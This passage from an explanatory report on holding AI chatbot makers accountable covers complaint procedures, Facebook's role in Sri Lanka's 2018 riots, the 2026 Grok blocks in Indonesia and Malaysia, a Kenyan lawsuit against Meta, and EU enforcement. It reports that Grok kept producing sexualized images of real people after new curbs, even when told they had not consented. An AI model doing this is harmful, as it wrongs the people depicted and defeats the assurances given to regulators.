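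| Equitable | Complainants can get the information and advice they need | Give users their own conversation and pay for an independent adviser |
| Transparent | Complainants hear about progress, and outsiders can judge the results | Publish the number, language and outcome of complaints |
| Rights-compatible | Outcomes respect human rights | Never make compensation depend on silence |
| A source of learning | The company uses complaints to prevent new harm | Turn every justified complaint into a test question |
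| Based on dialogue | The people it serves help design it, and both sides look for a solution | Let the residents' panel review the procedure every year |

Complaints from people who never used the product are the hardest to handle. For example, a man may suspect that the assistant advised his sister to hide their mother's diagnosis. The company should answer him, but it can't show him his sister's conversation. It can ask the assistant about the situation he describes, tell him what the assistant advises, and correct the advice if it is bad.

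Even a good complaints procedure will miss many problems. The mother can't complain about advice she never heard of, and a user who gets fluent but wrong legal information may blame the court rather than the product. Shift's *Pillar 3 of UNGP Remedy* treats company procedures as a complement to the state's, so a complainant should remain free to sue.

### Facebook in Sri Lanka

In late February 2018, anti-Muslim riots broke out in Ampara, in eastern Sri Lanka, and soon spread to the Kandy district. A widely shared video had falsely claimed that a Muslim restaurant owner admitted putting sterilisation pills in the food of Sinhalese men. Mobs burned mosques, shops and homes. Facebook's *Sri Lanka Human Rights Impact Assessment* (2020), its response to an outside assessment of its role, reports two deaths and ten injuries. The Jakarta Post's *Facebook apologizes for role in 2018 Sri Lanka unrest*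 (2020) reports at least three deaths and 20 injuries. The government declared a state of emergency and blocked Facebook.

Facebook had more than four million active users in Sri Lanka. In March 2018 it had two moderators who spoke Sinhala, both living abroad, according to a BuzzFeed News report cited by Tell MAMA, a British group that monitors anti-Muslim hatred.

*Assessing the Human Rights Impact of the Facebook Platform in Sri Lanka* (2018), which Facebook commissioned from the consultancy Article One, concluded that the platform had helped to spread rumours and hate speech, which may have led to violence. The consultants interviewed 29 organisations and experts and sat in on focus groups that Facebook ran with 150 regular users. Most of the civil-society groups said they had been trying to warn the company since 2009 and described it as largely unresponsive until the government blocked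 social media. Most people the consultants spoke to still defended Facebook, which had given women, gay people and activists a rare place to speak.

By September 2018, Facebook had 57 moderators covering Sri Lanka, a policy manager for the country and better software for detecting hate speech in Sinhala. That year it also introduced appeals against moderators' decisions and began removing rumours that could lead to imminent violence. It limited how often people could forward a message on WhatsApp, which it also owns, and says this cut the spread of the most-forwarded messages by 70%. It declined to hold open consultations on every change to its rules, citing the scale involved.

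The company published a summary of the assessment in May 2020, about 20 months after the fieldwork, and apologised for "the very real human rights impacts that resulted". ThePrint reports that it had by then hired its first director of human rights. Critics doubted that its priorities had changed. In IHRB's *Making Facebook’s New Human Rights Policy Real*, a researcher who had studied extremism on the platform since 2013 argued that the company still put growth first.

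Unlike a social network, a chatbot doesn't spread one person's rumour to a million others, although people can ask it to write the rumour. But problems with a chatbot are harder for outsiders to spot. Sri Lankan activists could collect hateful posts and send them to Facebook because the posts were public. Chatbot conversations are private, so nobody outside the company can see a pattern in the advice. Warnings from outside will therefore be rarer, and the company's own checks matter more.

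An AI developer is also more directly responsible for its product's advice than Facebook was for posts, which its users wrote. Fixes can be faster, since one new instruction may correct an answer for every user, but one careless update can also make it worse for everyone.

### The Grok blocks

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, poses both kinds of risk because it works inside Musk's social network, X. In January 2026 people were using it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images and posting them. Indonesia blocked it on 10 January and Malaysia a day later. Ng and Tarigan (2026), in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*, describe them as the first countries to do so. VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI* reports that Indonesia used a 2020 ministerial regulation on private electronic services, so the government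 didn't need a new AI law.

Malaysia's regulator had first written to X. According to Bernama, the Malaysian news agency, the regulator found that X had replied mainly about how users could report images and had ignored the risks in the tool's design. The criticism was fair, because a woman's neighbours may already have seen an image by the time anyone reports it.

Malaysia lifted its block on Grok on 23 January after X confirmed that it had put the required safeguards in place. Indonesia began to restore access about a week later, based on a letter from X, and threatened to block Grok again if the company broke its promises, as ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* reports. Both governments accepted the company's assurances and planned to check them afterwards.

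Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported on 3 February that Grok still made sexualized images when nine reporters tested it, even when they told it that the people shown had not consented. Grok's public account on X was producing fewer of them, according to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, so the most visible part of the product had improved more than the rest. A regulator could have run the same test before lifting the block.

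It is hard to know how much the blocks achieved, because xAI had restricted image-making to paying users shortly before them, and British and European regulators opened investigations in the same month. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Operational in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026) reports that some people in both countries got round the blocks with simple tools. But the blocks forced X to make written commitments to two governments within weeks. In the United States, two state attorneys general sued over the images only in November, according to The Star's *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

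### A Kenyan court and an American company

Courts work more slowly than ministries, but they hear both sides and give reasons. In December 2022, two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, petitioned Kenya's High Court against Meta, Facebook's owner. One of the Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg, says Facebook posts led to his father's killing in Ethiopia in 2021. The petitioners sued in Kenya because Meta's main moderation centre for Africa was then in Nairobi.

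Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025) sets out the arguments in the case, in which Global Witness is only an interested party despite the title. Meta argued that it had no employees in Kenya, that its moderation contract there had ended in March 2023, that Kenya's constitution did not apply to events in Ethiopia, and that users had agreed to take disputes to American courts.

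On 3 April 2025 the court ruled that it could hear the case. It found that the claims concerned constitutional rights, not just terms of service, and that the disputed facts about Meta's links to Kenya needed a trial. It asked the chief justice to appoint at least three judges. According to Katiba Institute, the questions in the case include how far platforms are responsible for harm their AI causes, whether their systems discriminate between regions, and how far Kenyan courts can judge cross-border digital decisions.

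The ruling did not find Meta liable. It is the latest step listed in Digital Policy Alert's case tracker, *Ethiopian researchers and Katiba Institute lawsuit against Meta*. The court postponed rulings due on 12 February 2026 in related cases that former moderators brought against Meta, according to Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya court postpones ruling in two cases against Meta*.

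The case shows that a clause naming American courts need not end a claim at the first hearing. It could also discourage companies from having local staff or contractors, because Meta's moderators in Nairobi were part of the claimed link to Kenya. A developer with no staff, contractors or sales in Sri Lanka would be harder to sue there, but it would also understand the country less.

### Large markets and small ones

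Some laws deal with this by covering foreign companies wherever their staff are. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, and it can apply to a system abroad if people use its output in the EU. Okoro and Radeljić give the example of a credit score calculated in Lagos for a European lender. Article 54 of the Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, to appoint a representative in the EU who keeps the technical documents and answers the authorities. It exempts most free open-source models. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has a similar rule for large foreign companies.

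Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model or have experts test it, order the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have a later compliance deadline.

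For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million. If Sri Lanka banned the advice assistant, the developer would lose its share of $200,000 a year, less than one three-thousandth of the maximum fine.

The EU uses its powers to protect people in the EU, so its officials are unlikely to check a model's advice in Tamil about a dying parent. Sri Lankans benefit from EU enforcement when a developer responds by changing the model for everyone, but not when it adds a filter that works only in Europe. They can also read the summaries of training data that the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish.

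Small countries still have some leverage. Sri Lankan groups told Article One that Facebook had ignored them for years, and that its attitude changed when the government blocked it. A block embarrasses the company, and other governments may copy it. But it also cuts off everyone who uses the product responsibly, and threatening one works only if the company wants to stay in the country.

Small countries have little leverage over a developer's home government, which can order the developer to cut off foreign users. *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (Dey, Dastin and Thomas, 2026) reported a US order of this kind in June 2026.

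### Who holds the evidence

A regulator with clear legal powers still needs information. Okoro and Radeljić compared the law in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt by applying the same business scenarios to each. All four already had rules on data protection, finance and cybersecurity that could support oversight of AI. But the study treats a company's control of evidence as just as important as its policies. A bank might have careful policies but be unable to examine the model it rents, because the vendor holds the test results and change history and may refuse to share them, citing security or intellectual property. A local subsidiary might have to use a system that its parent company chose, without seeing the contract.

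The study relies on documents and hypothetical cases, so it can't show how often vendors refuse. If a bank can't get enough information, the study advises it to record the gap, seek better contract terms, use the system for fewer purposes, or formally accept the risk. Accepting the risk is a poor choice when the risk falls on patients who have no say in the decision.

In the Sri Lankan case, the information is in several places:

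| What a regulator might ask for | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Training data, and tests of the model in Sinhala and Tamil | The developer, if it ran such tests |
| Dates and contents of model updates | The developer |
| System instructions, filters and test results for the finished app | The company |
| Complaints and incident records | The company |
| Translation checks and promotional claims | The Sri Lankan partner |

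A law that covers only the local partner would therefore reach the least useful documents.

### Acting together, buying and contracting

Small countries could gain leverage by making the same demands of AI companies. In *Grok*, Trajano (2026) argues that the members of ASEAN, the South-East Asian association, should set common expectations for these companies, including risk assessments, quick removal of harmful images and talks with regulators before launch. Without common expectations, companies face different rules in each country, and people remain unprotected where the rules are weakest. But ASEAN works by consensus, which is slow, and its governments agree more readily about child abuse images than about political speech. Sri Lanka isn't a member, and its own regional association, SAARC, has not held a summit since 2014. Sri Lanka would probably do better to share tests with Singapore,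 Malaysia and the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where many people also use Tamil.

Governments can set conditions on the AI products they buy without passing a new law or reaching an agreement with neighbouring countries. For example, a health ministry can refuse to buy a chatbot unless the seller provides results from tests in Sinhala and Tamil, gives 60 days' notice of model changes, reports serious incidents within a day and lets the ministry suspend the service. These terms protect only people who use public services, though other buyers can copy them.

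A private deployer can ask its developer for the same terms, preferably together with other customers, and can threaten to leave if it can easily switch models. Contracts don't help the sick mother directly, since she hasn't signed one, so the deployer's contract with its developer should require the developer to help investigate complaints from people who aren't customers.

### When a government wants censorship

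A government that wanted to silence people could also use every one of these powers. There was good reason to block Grok, since making sexual images of real people without their consent wrongs them in any country. The ministry responsible for Indonesia's block has used its powers more widely. According to *Monitoring figures on social media takedowns in Indonesia* (2026), two Indonesian groups had counted 127 restricted or removed social-media posts by 8 November, and attributed 94 of them to the ministry's requests. The ministry offered to compare records and said it was preparing a system of public notices. The count alone doesn't show how many removals were unjustified, and outsiders can't judge them until the ministry publishes its reasons.

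Sri Lanka has similar risks. In 2024 its parliament passed the Online Safety Act over the objections of journalists and human-rights groups. The act gave a commission the power to order the removal of statements it considers false.

| Power | How a government could misuse it | What would limit the misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a product | Punish it for discussing war crimes | Published reasons, review by a judge within days, and an expiry date |
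| Requiring a local representative | Threaten that person with prison | Fines for the company only, and a right to appoint a law firm |
| Demanding records | Find out who asked about protests or being gay | Test results and totals for regulators; conversations only by a judge's order |
| Lawsuits | Exhaust a company with claims from officials | Early dismissal of baseless claims, and public hearings |
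| Regional rules | Spread the strictest member's censorship | A short list of specific harms |
| Public purchasing and contracts | Put the official version of history into schools | Publication of the contract and the system instructions |

Serving as a local representative can be dangerous. India's 2021 rules required large social networks to appoint a resident compliance officer who could face prosecution. In May that year, Delhi police visited Twitter's offices after the company labelled a ruling-party spokesman's post as manipulated.

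If a ministry orders the Sri Lankan assistant to stop discussing civilian deaths in 2009, the company should ask for a written order that names the law, challenge it if a court will hear the case, and publish it if that is legal. If the company has to comply, it should remove as little as possible, only in Sri Lanka, and tell users that it has removed information. It should delete conversations early enough that it has no record of who asked about the deaths.

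If the ministry wants the assistant to state that no civilians died, the company should refuse, even if it then has to withdraw its answers about the war or leave the country. Giving students no answer is better than giving them a false one, because a student who believes a false answer has no reason to look elsewhere.
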